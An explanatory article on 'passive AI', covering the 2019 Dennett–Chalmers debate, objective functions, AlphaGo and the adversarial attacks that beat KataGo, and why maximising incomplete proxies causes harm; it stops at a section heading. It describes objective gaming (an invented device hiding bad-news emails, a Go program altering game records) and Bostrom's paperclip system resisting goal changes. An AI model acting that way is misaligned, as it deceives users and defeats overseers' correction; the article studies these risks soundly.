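# Passive AI systems: optimising an objective chosen by others, and the risk of letting them act on their own solutions

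## The Dennett–Chalmers exchange of 2019 and the idea of passive AI

Passive AI is a term for artificial intelligence systems that learn from large amounts of data to do well on a task that someone else has chosen. The philosopher Andy Clark, then at the University of Sussex, used the term in spring 2019 in a written comment on a public conversation between two other philosophers, Daniel Dennett and David Chalmers. His examples were winning at the board game Go and improving the manufacture of paperclips. Clark agreed with Dennett and Chalmers that people need to be careful about what they ask such a system to do and how much power they give it to carry out its own solution.

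All three philosophers assumed familiarity with some terms from machine learning, the branch of computing in which a program improves at a task through exposure to data, whereas older software followed rules that a programmer had written. An invented example can explain most of these terms.

### The vocabulary, in one example

Suppose a company builds a living-room device to keep a household happy. In the evening, the device chooses which songs, jokes and old films to play. The company cannot measure happiness, but it can count smiles using the device's camera, so its engineers treat more smiles as better performance. The smile count is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended goal, which is happiness.

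The engineers next write a formula that turns the device's behaviour over an evening into a single score. Machine-learning researchers call such a formula the objective function. For this device it could be

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is 1 if the camera detects a smile in minute $t$ and 0 if it does not, $T$ is the number of minutes in the evening, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over many evenings. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the program, possibly millions of them, which together determine what it plays in any situation. Training is the automatic search for values of $\theta$ that make $J$ large. The device plays a joke, the camera registers a smile or fails to, and the training procedure shifts the numbers slightly so that choices followed by smiles become more likely. Each $r_t$ is a reward, and researchers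 call this kind of trial and error reinforcement learning.

The camera software also needs training, but of a different kind, called supervised learning. Engineers show it thousands of photographs that people have labelled "smiling" or "not smiling", and the training procedure adjusts the software until its answers match the labels. In supervised learning, the objective function is usually a measure of error, called a loss, which training reduces.

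The formula for $J$ has no term for happiness or for how a smile came about. A grimace that the camera software misclassifies as a smile adds as much to the score as a real one.

Engineers use "agent" for any system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal. By that standard, the device is a modest agent. Philosophers often require more of an agent, as Dennett did.

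### Tools and colleagues

Dennett, of Tufts University, and Chalmers, of New York University, met on 9 March 2019 before more than 1,200 people at Pioneer Works in Brooklyn. The editor John Brockman moderated, and the website Edge published the transcript, Brockman's *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (2019), on 10 April. Superintelligence here meant AI that is to people roughly what people are to mice. Both men thought it possible in principle, but Dennett compared it to a bridge across the Atlantic, which he said was also possible but which nobody was going to build.

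In "What Can We Do?", his chapter in *Possible Minds*, edited by Brockman, Dennett (2019) had already set out what he wanted in place of superintelligence. WIRED printed an adapted version that February as *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?* (2019). The essay starts from a 1950 warning by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, that machines, "though helpless by themselves", could let some people tighten their control over the rest. Dennett argued that AI systems are helpless in the sense that they are not agents at all, because nobody can move them by offering them reasons, a test he took from Kant. He wrote that they extract patterns from what people have made and do not "yet" reflect on their own thinking or goals. He recommended keeping them that way, which he expected to take political and legal work.

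In Brooklyn, Dennett summarised this as "smart tools, intelligent tools, not artificial colleagues". He used "colleague" to mean something that can be a co-author and bear moral responsibility for a decision, whereas a tool advises or computes, and a person makes the decision and is responsible for the result.

Dennett argued that a robot with digital software could not bear responsibility because it has very little to lose. He once asked a seminar at Tufts to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf, not on behalf of a human owner. Such a robot might understand the clauses, but a promise is credible because the person who makes it stands to lose something by breaking it. Prison would barely inconvenience the robot unless its makers had given it a desire to move around that it could not disable. Taking it apart would not kill it if a copy of its software survived.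 Dennett asked readers to imagine people who could be backed up in the same way. Someone backed up on Friday night could dive off a high bridge without a bungee cord on Saturday and enjoy the video on Sunday.

One weakness in this argument is that nobody can jail a company either, yet companies sign contracts, because a court can take their money. A robot that owned property and depended on it might come closer to making a credible promise than Dennett allowed. His practical conclusion still holds for the systems he had in mind, which owned nothing and for which some person or firm would have to be responsible.

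The essay also proposes ways to keep AI systems as tools. People had begun to make life-or-death decisions on advice from systems whose inner workings they could not follow, so Dennett wanted governments to license the operators and make them post bonds, as they do with pharmacists and crane drivers. Insurers would then press the makers to search for weaknesses. In a normal Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by talking to both. Dennett imagined an inverted version that tests the judge, who gets no licence until he or she can find the gaps in the system. Manufacturers would have to publish lists, longer than the side effects in a drug advertisement, of the sorts of question their product cannot responsibly answer, and would face heavy penalties for leaving things out. He hoped the result would be something like an oracle, a box of truths with some falsehoods mixed in,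 that has no personality and no fear of death.

He expected people to resist. In Brooklyn he told the audience about Cog, an MIT robot he had worked on with the roboticist Rodney Brooks. One of his teaching assistants shook its hand and screamed that it was alive. The arm was clamped to a bench at the time, detached from the robot's shoulder, but its springy joints were enough to make it seem alive. One person's reaction is weak evidence, but the story explains why Dennett regarded humanlike voices and faces on AI products as false advertising. He feared that people who mistook a tool for a colleague would let it make decisions it could not be held responsible for. This and a growing dependence on such tools worried him more than superintelligence did.

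### From the map to the car

Chalmers called Dennett's picture a beautiful vision but doubted that it was realistic. He took up an analogy he credited to Dennett's chapter, in which Google Maps shows a driver a route and the driver still has to follow it. For a long time the navigation software in a Tesla worked the same way. Then Tesla added a "navigate on autopilot" button, which let the car follow the route itself, steering and changing from one motorway to another. It could not yet do this on ordinary city streets, and the driver could still stop it or enter a new destination.

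With the button, the destination and, more or less, the route stay the same, but the system carries out the plan instead of the person. Chalmers expected the same change wherever keeping a human in the loop costs time or money. His examples were stock markets, scientific research and weapons, where a system that now advises a soldier on targets might later fire by itself.

Dennett did not dispute the incentives. He asked how much autonomy anyone wants, and said that for him the word is a synonym for free will. If the market did produce machines autonomous in that sense, he said, "then we're in for a very bad future indeed". His more immediate worry was that people would give machines more autonomy than the machines can handle.

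Chalmers then proposed a less demanding definition of autonomy for the debate, under which a system is autonomous if it has a wide variety of goals and the power to achieve them. He thought that human safety depends on what an AI can do rather than on the hard question of whether it has free will or consciousness.

Under this definition, autonomy is a matter of degree, depending on how varied a system's goals can be and how much power it has to act on them. DeepMind's program AlphaZero taught itself Go from scratch and plays it better than any human, but it has one goal and can act only on the board. A map application accepts almost any destination but cannot move anything. The car on the motorway has a little of both variety and power. A system needs neither free will nor the ability to sign a contract to count as autonomous to some degree.

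Dennett and Chalmers were to some extent answering different questions. Dennett wanted to know who is answerable for a decision, so he needed a definition that includes responsibility. Chalmers wanted to know what will happen, which doesn't depend on responsibility, since a car can hit a pedestrian whether or not anyone could hold the car to account. A system may therefore fail Dennett's test completely, because it cannot answer for anything, and still pass Chalmers's, because it has many goals and ample means. Brockman read out a question to Dennett from the computer scientist Stuart Russell about this kind of system. It is worse than either man's preferred case because people hand decisions to a machine that cannot take responsibility for them.

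Dennett and Chalmers were closer on where a machine's goals would come from. Dennett saw two routes. Engineers could install goals from the top down, like the laws Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots, but he thought this approach was brittle and much harder than people suppose. Or they could let systems learn and evolve from the bottom up, in which case "we will not be in control". Chalmers described the learning route in more detail. He said a machine-learning system is always optimising something, and a good one gets closer and closer to the ideal described by its objective function, such as matching the labels on a set of images or winning every game of Go. People may choose the objective function, but he said of the trained system, "How it does it is not up to us."

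In that sentence, the designers decide what counts as success, and training finds the method. An odd method is harmless when the system only plays Go. But once a system can act on its solutions, Chalmers argued, its makers have an enormous responsibility to get the objective function right. A self-driving car needs to reach the destination, but it must also avoid hitting anyone and obey the traffic laws, and its designers have to remember to include all of these in the objective. He gave two examples of failure. In one, an AI makes paperclips at humanity's expense. In the other, the designers want people to be happy but test for happiness by looking for smiles, so the AI plasters smiles on everyone's faces.

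At one point Chalmers took some comfort in the idea that makers could at least understand an AI if it had one simple objective that they knew. People, by contrast, are unpredictable because evolution has given them many small, messy objective functions. This is hard to reconcile with his own smile example, in which the objective is also very simple. Makers who know what a system maximises know which outcomes score well, but not which of those outcomes the system will bring about, or how.

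Both men thought that capable agents were a long way off. Chalmers said in March 2019 that human-level general intelligence would not arrive within twenty years but might arrive this century, and that superintelligence would take more than fifty years. Dennett said that Watson, the IBM program that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, was a fraction of one per cent of an intelligent, conscious AI, and that turning it into an autonomous agent would take many person-centuries of work that nobody yet knew how to do. These were informal judgements made on stage, and neither man gave a method for reaching them. Many person-centuries of work also need not take long, since a thousand engineers do ten in a year. Since then companies have built general-purpose systems on large language models, which are programs that learn by predicting text. By 2026 some of these systems write and run software and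 work for hours on a task without a person at every step. Researchers still dispute whether any of them has human-level general intelligence, but Chalmers's definition requires only a fair variety of goals and some power to pursue them, and systems that meet it arrived well within his twenty years.

### Clark's two comments

Edge published a reply by Clark alongside the transcript, and the MindBlog post *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (1 May 2019) reproduced the reply's last two paragraphs. Clark divided possible AI minds into two categories that he called reasonably distinct. He thought Dennett and Chalmers had mostly been discussing "passive AI minds", which are driven by large data sets and optimise their performance relative to an objective function imposed by somebody outside the system. He was more worried about active AI, which starts from one very general imperative and forms its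 own goals by acting in an environment.

Clark returned to the point in *Perception As Controlled Hallucination* (2019), a longer conversation that Edge published on 6 June. He said there was "something rather passive" about the systems under discussion, because they did not seem to inhabit bodies or worlds and were solutions to problems in a space with neither. He thought the debate neglected action, particularly action that improves the actor's own information. A chicken, for example, bobs its head to get cues about depth that it cannot get by standing still. A program that learns from a fixed collection of photographs cannot move to get a view that the collection lacks.

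"Passive" describes a system with two features. Other people chose its objective, and it has little contact with the world, in that it learns from data it did not gather and outputs an answer or a move in a game. The 2019 examples mostly had both features, so it was natural to use one word for both.

A system can pursue an objective chosen by others and still act on the world, as some of the 2019 examples already did. AlphaZero learned Go from scratch, using the results of its own play, so it did not quite fit the picture of a system waiting for data, although its world was only a board. The Tesla is a clearer example. Its driver chose the destination and its makers chose the other criteria for good driving, but its software still moved a heavy car along a motorway at speed. Engineers can connect the same trained program to a screen or to a steering wheel without changing its objective.

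Clark's later work relies on the second feature. He returned to the word "passive" in a paper on the generative AI that had appeared since, written with three others and Karl Friston, the neuroscientist whose theory lies behind Clark's idea of active AI. In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024) call the models inside generative AI passive because, unlike the models in a living organism, they do not have to capture and control what the senses register as a result of action. This contrast does not depend on who chose the objective. Pezzulo and colleagues are concerned with understanding, which they think requires an embodied agent that keeps testing its model of the world, so contact with the world is the right feature for them to single out.

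For questions of safety, passive AI is better defined as AI whose objective others have chosen than as AI that cannot act on the world. Clark's 2019 warning suggests the same. He said that people should be careful about how much power passive systems have to implement their solutions, which would be pointless advice if passive systems had no such power by definition. A passive system may have no contact with the world or a great deal, depending on what its owners connect it to.

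### What is asked, and how much power

Clark's sentence about care covers two things people can control: what they ask of a system, by choosing and correcting its objective function, and the system's power, meaning the range of effects it can have without a person carrying them out.

The living-room device shows how they differ. Its engineers might notice that it plays the same slapstick film every night because the film reliably makes people smile. They might then change what they ask of the device by adding a rating that the family gives the next morning. Or they might leave the formula alone and reduce the device's power by letting it only suggest titles on a screen, so that nothing plays until someone in the room agrees.

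Now suppose that the company instead gives the device a payment card and access to the family's messages. It can order wine, invite the neighbours round, or hold back an email with bad news until after bedtime, all of which might raise the smile count. The formula worked tolerably well when the device could only play films. It is much worse now, because it ranks a far larger set of actions and gives no weight to money, privacy or honesty. Chalmers tied the duty to get the objective right to the moment at which systems become able to act, because an objective has to cover more when a system can do more.

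Dennett and Chalmers emphasised different controls. Dennett's tool has almost no power; it gives advice, and a person who can answer for the decision makes it. Chalmers expected people to give up that restriction, so he placed his hope mainly in the choice of objective. Clark endorsed both cautions, and there is a good reason to want both. To get the objective right, designers must think in advance of everything that matters and that the formula might leave out. Limiting the system's power takes less foresight. The family can turn down the slapstick film without having predicted that the device would pick it, or knowing which term the formula lacked.

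But somebody has to look at the suggestion and be able to judge it. Dennett conceded that even experts would have good reason not to trust their own judgement over that of their tools, and a person who approves whatever appears on the screen restricts the device very little. The check also takes time on every decision, which is why Chalmers expected armies and financial firms to remove it.

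## How training on a fixed objective finds solutions nobody specified

Chalmers's point that designers do not choose a trained system's method follows from how training works. If designers did choose it, Clark's two controls would matter much less.

### The training loop

Training usually starts with the parameters, the adjustable numbers $\theta$, at random values. The system takes an input, such as a photograph, and produces an output, such as the word "smiling". The objective function gives that output a numerical score. The training program then calculates, for each parameter, whether a slight increase would have made the score better or worse, and moves every parameter a little in the better direction. It repeats this with the next input, or more often the next batch of inputs, and may do so millions of times for a large system.

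Two formulas cover most of the objectives in use. In supervised learning, where people supply the right answers, the formula is the average loss over a data set:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of $N$ examples, $y_i$ is its label, $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the system's answer, and $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the answer gets further from the label.

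In reinforcement learning, the formula is the expected discounted reward, which training makes as large as it can:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t\right]$$

This is the living-room device's formula plus a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a reward that arrives a hundred steps after the first counts for about 37% as much as it would at the first step. If $\gamma$ is 1, every smile in the evening counts the same.

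Both formulas score results. Suppose two programs give the same answers on all $N$ photographs, one because it responds to the curve of the mouth and the other because the smiling people happened to sit in a sunnier studio. They have the same loss, so $L$ does not favour the first. Designers can also score the means, because $r_t$ may depend on anything they can measure. If they dislike loud jokes, they can subtract half a point for every minute above a certain volume. But somebody has to think of the volume, measure it and decide how to weigh it against a smile. Any means that nobody scored carries no penalty, and training will use it if it raises the total.

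### Winning by half a point

Go is a clear example because its objective is so short. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board. A player who completely surrounds a group of enemy stones captures it. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. White received 7.5 points for moving second, and the half point ruled out draws.

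DeepMind gave the program a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with nothing before the end of the game and no discount. The second formula then shrinks to

$$J = P(\text{win}) - P(\text{loss}) = 2P(\text{win}) - 1$$

and the margin of victory has dropped out. Take two possible moves, with invented numbers. One wins 85% of the time, usually by twenty points. The other wins 95% of the time, usually by half a point. The first scores 0.7 and the second 0.9, so training and search both favour the second.

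When AlphaGo was ahead, it sometimes gave away a point or two for no visible return. This puzzled commentators and looked careless, because people treat a big lead as insurance against their own later mistakes. AlphaGo chose moves by their estimated chance of winning, and the size of the win didn't count. To get bigger wins, DeepMind could have made the final reward equal to the margin, but the program would probably have taken more risks.

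### Move 37 and the end of human examples

The best-known unforeseen solution came in the second game. On move 37, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones. Players often make this kind of move one line lower, because on the fifth line it seems to give the opponent too much secure territory along the side. One commentator said on air that he had thought it was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply, and AlphaGo went on to win the game.

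DeepMind's researchers later reported that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in ten thousand. It could make this estimate because the team had first trained a network, by supervised learning, to predict the moves of strong human players. They then improved the network by having it play against versions of itself, and trained another to estimate who would win from a given position. During a game, a search procedure tried promising moves several steps ahead and checked where they led. The search used what the network had learned from human games to decide where to look first, but the choice of move depended on the estimated chance of winning. AlphaGo could therefore choose a move that almost no human would make, if the search kept finding that it led to wins.

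In 2017 DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero without any human games. It began with random moves and learned only by playing itself. After three days it won 100 games to nil against the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol. DeepMind then used much the same procedure to train AlphaZero to play chess and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess.

David Wu, who created KataGo, a free Go program built along similar lines, explains the procedure in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A neural network looks at a position and gives its best guesses for the next move and each side's chance of winning. A search on top of the network reads ahead and corrects some of those guesses, so the combination plays better than the network alone. The combination plays many games against itself, and training then adjusts the network to predict the stronger play. The search can start from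 the improved network in the next round. For a single position, leaving out a term that keeps the parameters small, AlphaZero's loss is

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log p(a)$$

where $z$ is the result of the game (+1 or −1), $v$ is the network's forecast of it, $\pi(a)$ is the share of its effort that the search gave to move $a$, and $p(a)$ is the probability the network gave to that move. This is supervised learning, except that the program produced all the "right answers" itself. Nobody labelled any move as good.

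Self-play therefore removed the program's last source of human habits. Chalmers told the Brooklyn audience that AlphaZero's way of learning was "wholly out of whack" with a person's, according to Brockman's transcript. The effect predates DeepMind. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained a backgammon program, TD-Gammon, on about 1.5 million games against itself. As with AlphaZero, the surprises were improvements, and expert players adopted the program's unusual choices for some opening moves.

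### The attacks on KataGo

Lee's one win in Seoul was an early sign that AlphaGo could misjudge a position. In the fourth game he played an unexpected move and AlphaGo answered badly. By DeepMind's account, AlphaGo's estimate of its chances of winning did not fall until several moves later.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for such weaknesses systematically. They trained an attacking program with an AlphaZero-style loop, except that its opponent was always a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, and when it read ahead it could use KataGo's network to predict the replies. It had no other advantage and could only place stones or pass.

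Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules in use. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo with search switched off, and training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Go players fairly objected that under the rules most people use, the attacker's few stranded stones would have been removed as dead and KataGo would have won.

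The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 of its next games, so the researchers trained another. The new attacker won without exploiting a quirk of scoring. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

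More search helped KataGo only somewhat. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of steps of reading ahead for each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than any human, but the attacker beat it in 97% of games. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour a move on good home hardware, the attacker still won 72% of a smaller sample of 50 games.

The attacker is a second example of a solution nobody specified. Wang and colleagues hoped to expose a weakness in KataGo, so they rewarded the attacker for beating it. The attacker learned to do that but is still terrible at Go and loses to ordinary amateurs.

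People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the paper's authors and a strong amateur, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and he won even after giving it nine free stones at the start. A professional with that head start would almost never lose. Other players have since beaten several other leading programs in the same way, so the fault is not unique to KataGo.

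The formula for average loss suggests how a program can be so strong and so weak at once. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the positions in training contain rings. Then

$$L = (1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{ordinary}} + \varepsilon\,L_{\text{ring}}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a hundred thousand, a network can misjudge every ring on the board and hardly raise its loss. An attacker who steers each game towards a ring makes this rare case common. In the Go Magic interview, Wu likewise says that rings are very rare in the training games, so the network extrapolates from ordinary groups. A group survives if it encloses two separate empty points that the opponent cannot fill. As a rule of thumb, players judge whether such a point is secure by counting how many of the four points diagonal to it the opponent holds. The rule works for most groups but fails when a group loops back on itself. People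 can find this confusing at first, but they usually understand it after a short explanation.

### How the defences fared

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from ring positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning, except in some games where KataGo barely searched. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired program, and it began winning again with a slightly different ring.

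In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of that defence and two defences of their own. They put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat it and it then learned to beat the attacker. They also built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of network, because KataGo's convolutional network combines information mainly from neighbouring points and so might have trouble with large rings. The table gives the results of newly trained ring attackers and one figure from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a shorter account of the same research.

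| Program under attack | Defence | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | none | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | practice from ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | more of the same practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | more of the same practice | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | positions from newer attackers added | 65,536 | 56% |
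| KataGo after nine rounds | repeated attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | different network | 65,536 | 78% |

Each attacker had a different amount of training, so the rows do not show a clean trend, and the rise from 27% to 56% does not mean that KataGo got worse. The defences did make attacks harder. One fresh attacker won 81% of its games against the nine-round version at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Still, no defence held against every new attacker. Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness unrelated to rings, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then cannot take one back because the rules forbid repeating a position. That attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, though its win rate falls faster with extra search.

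The transformer result makes the network's design unlikely to be the cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that only plays opponents with its own weaknesses has little chance to discover them. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that a network mixing the two designs cut the original attacker's success rate from 70% to 24%. But the test used a set of 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, and defending against an attacker that doesn't adapt has consistently been easier than defending against one that does. The paper's full-size Go networks also learned from human games, so the comparison provides little evidence about self-play.

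KataGo moved to a transformer design in 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a notice from a company that sells Go analysis, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings in complicated fights. KataGo also played well on average in 2022, when attacks could beat it, so these improvements don't show whether it now resists attacks. Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but that the weakness is "still unsolved" as a research problem.

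### Why none of this does harm in Go

Nobody specified AlphaGo's wasted points, move 37 or KataGo's doomed rings of stones, and all of them were harmless because Go meets two conditions. First, the objective nearly matches the intended goal, since people who build a Go program want it to win under the rules and they score it on wins. Second, the program can only place stones, so the worst it can do is lose. An unforeseen solution can cause harm only if at least one of these conditions fails.

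Suppose the objective is badly chosen but the system has no more power than before. A company might reward its Go app for the minutes a customer spends playing. If close games keep people playing longer, training could produce an app that gives up its leads to keep games close. A tired customer might then play until two in the morning and lose sleep before work. The harm is small, and the app still only places stones.

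Even when the objective is right, a failure can do more harm if the system has more power. KataGo failed to achieve a well-chosen objective in positions that training seldom reached, but this only lost it games of Go. Wang and colleagues mention automated trading and self-driving cars as places where a similar failure could be disastrous. A car that drives very well on average can still judge a rare situation as badly as KataGo judges rings of stones, and it can't run a search of ten million visits at a junction to correct the mistake.

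The two conditions also depend on each other, as they did when the living-room device got a payment card. "Win the game" is a nearly perfect statement of what DeepMind wanted only because the program is limited to the board, where it has to win by placing stones better than its opponent. If the same program could operate the tournament's computer, it could also get its +1 by running down the opponent's clock or altering the record of the position.

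## Why maximising an incomplete objective can make things worse

Clark's advice to be careful about what people ask of such systems goes back at least to Norbert Wiener, whose 1950 warning was Dennett's starting point. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory whose owner has programmed it for maximum productivity. The factory may bankrupt him with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener also imagined a machine that learns to fight a push-button war by playing war games. If the rules for winning differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but destroys the country.

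Wiener limited his warning to machines that act so fast and irrevocably that people cannot efficiently interfere once they have started them. He argued that the owners of such a machine need to check beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". An owner who walks through the warehouse every evening doesn't need to be so sure, because they can intervene if something is going wrong.

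### The paperclip maximiser

The paperclips that Chalmers and Clark mentioned echo a thought experiment in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), about a superintelligence whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom first used it to argue that an artificial mind need not have humanlike motives. Later in the paper, a well-meaning team of programmers creates such a system by making a big mistake in designing its goals, and it turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

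The story assumes that the system vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, has a single, clearly identified top goal, and has enough power to defeat anybody who tries to stop it. It also assumes that the system resists changes to its goal. Bostrom's reason is that a system that judges its options by the number of paperclips they lead to would expect fewer paperclips if its goal changed. He thought that this reasoning need not apply to people, who may have no top goal at all. It may not apply to a trained program either, since training on an objective function adjusts numbers in the program and does not necessarily make that function the program's goal.

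Bostrom's paperclip maximiser illustrates that a sufficiently powerful system could destroy people without malice, because its goal gives them no weight. He chose paperclips because they are arbitrary, and did not predict that anyone would build such a system. Despite this danger, he thought the overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible.

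But a goal that includes only paperclips is an extreme case. Real designers include some of what matters and omit the rest. Much weaker systems can do harm under an objective like that, and a small calculation shows how.

### A factory that counts only output

An invented factory has 100 units of effort to spend each week. It spends $x$ units on output and the remaining $100 - x$ on upkeep, which covers oiling the machines, mending the roof and checking the fire exits. The owner cares about both, and the factory's true value to him is

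$$V(x) = \ln x + \ln(100 - x)$$

The natural logarithm, $\ln$, gives diminishing returns. Doubling the effort on upkeep adds the same 0.69 to the value whether it goes from 1 unit to 2 or from 40 to 80. The owner can count the goods shipped but has no measure of the roof's condition, so he tells the factory's control system to make the proxy $x$ as large as possible.

| Effort on output (the proxy) | Effort on upkeep | True value |
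|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 7.38 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 2.30 |

If the factory starts at 20, the proxy works well for a while. An extra unit of output effort changes the true value by about

$$V'(x) = \frac{1}{x} - \frac{1}{100 - x}$$

which is positive below 50 and negative above it. The factory is still better off than it was at the start until $x$ reaches 80, where the value is back to 7.38. After that, the losses grow quickly. The step from 99 to 99.9 raises output effort by less than 1% and removes nine tenths of the remaining upkeep. Each further tenfold cut in upkeep takes another 2.30 off the value, and there is no limit to how far it can fall.

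The proxy rises with every row of the table, so an owner who watches only $x$ sees steady progress. His experience between 20 and 50 gives him good reason to trust the proxy.

### The general theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that the same thing happens in a wide class of cases. They describe the world by a list of attributes, such as output and upkeep. People want more of every attribute, but resources are too limited to provide unlimited amounts of all of them. The designer's objective, or proxy, can include only some of the attributes. The system then changes the world step by step, pushing the proxy towards its maximum, or upwards forever if it has none.

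Write $s$ for a state of the world, $U(s)$ for its true value to people, and $C(s) \le 0$ for the requirement that resources allow it. The theorem concerns the set

$$\{\, s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u \,\}$$

of states that are possible and worth at least $u$. If this set is compact (closed and bounded) for every $u$, then maximising the proxy can drive the true value down to any level one cares to name, provided that some unmentioned attribute is able to fall low enough. This holds for every continuous proxy that increases with the attributes it mentions, and it doesn't matter which algorithm does the maximising. If the set is not compact for some $u$, the guarantee of harm fails.

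Compactness means roughly that going too far in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or bad. Diminishing returns are the usual reason. If the owner valued output and upkeep at a constant rate, so that $V = x + (100 - x)$, shifting effort between them would never matter, because $V$ would always be 100. With logarithms, each further unit of effort shifted from one to the other gains less and loses more.

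The other condition concerns how low the quantity the designer left out can fall. If a safety law forces the factory to spend at least 30 units on upkeep, the control system has to stop at $x = 70$. The true value there is 7.65, which is below the best possible but above the starting value of 7.38, so the owner still gains even though the objective is just as incomplete as before.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but put only two of these in the objective. Whichever two they choose, the overall value in the model first rises and eventually falls below its starting level.

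The paper also derives remedies. One is to forbid the system from changing any attribute that the objective doesn't mention, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain. This can be restrictive. For example, if the factory must hold upkeep at 80, it has only 20 units left for output and cannot improve. It is also hard to freeze attributes that nobody has managed to list.

Another remedy is to keep revising the objective. At $x = 20$, one more unit of effort is worth 1/20 if spent on output and 1/80 if spent on upkeep, so the owner should reward output. At 50 the two are worth the same, and if the factory overshoots to 60, he should reward upkeep for a while. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such revisions keep improving matters as long as the system wastes no resources, changes the world slowly compared with the time between revisions, and leaves people free to make them. If the system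 might waste resources, the safest course in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. In the model, combining revisions with a freeze on everything the current objective omits leads to the best possible state.

The owner never has to write down the whole of $V$ for this to work, but at each revision he has to know what currently matters most at the margin. This may be difficult if the neglected attribute is the state of a roof that has not leaked yet.

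### Four versions of Goodhart's law

Economists know a more general form of the problem as Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) traces it to Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, which it calls extremal, causal, adversarial and regressional.

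The factory is an extremal case. Output and true value rise together within the factory's normal operating range, but optimisation pushes it beyond that range, where they no longer do.

In a causal case, the proxy and the goal are correlated because something else causes both. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so length predicts quality. If a system pads its answers, they get longer but no better.

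A case is adversarial only if the system manipulates the proxy itself. For example, a shift manager who knows that head office counts crates might fill some with broken bottles to raise the count.

The regressional case is the easiest to calculate. A company ranks its shift managers by one month's output, which depends partly on skill and partly on luck. Let $V$ be a manager's true skill and $S = V + e$ the measured score, with all three quantities taken relative to their averages. The error $e$ is independent of $V$. Now look for the number $k$ that makes the leftover $V - kS$ uncorrelated with the score:

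$$\mathrm{Cov}(V - kS,\, S) = \sigma_V^2 - k(\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_e^2) = 0$$

where $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of skill and luck. If both follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, a leftover that is uncorrelated with the score is also independent of it, and so averages zero at every score. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] = k s, \qquad k = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

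The expected true value is the score multiplied by $k$, the share of the score's variance that comes from differences in true value. If skill and luck vary equally, $k$ is one half, so a manager who made 10,000 more bottles than average is expected to owe about 5,000 of them to skill.

Regression by itself causes disappointment but no harm, because the expected true value still rises with the score and the top scorer is still the best choice. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form of the law to overcome, because Bayesian statistics amounts to applying $k$ in advance. The correction changes the company's choice only if some scores are noisier than others, as when one manager has worked for a week and another for a year.

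### Heavy-tailed errors

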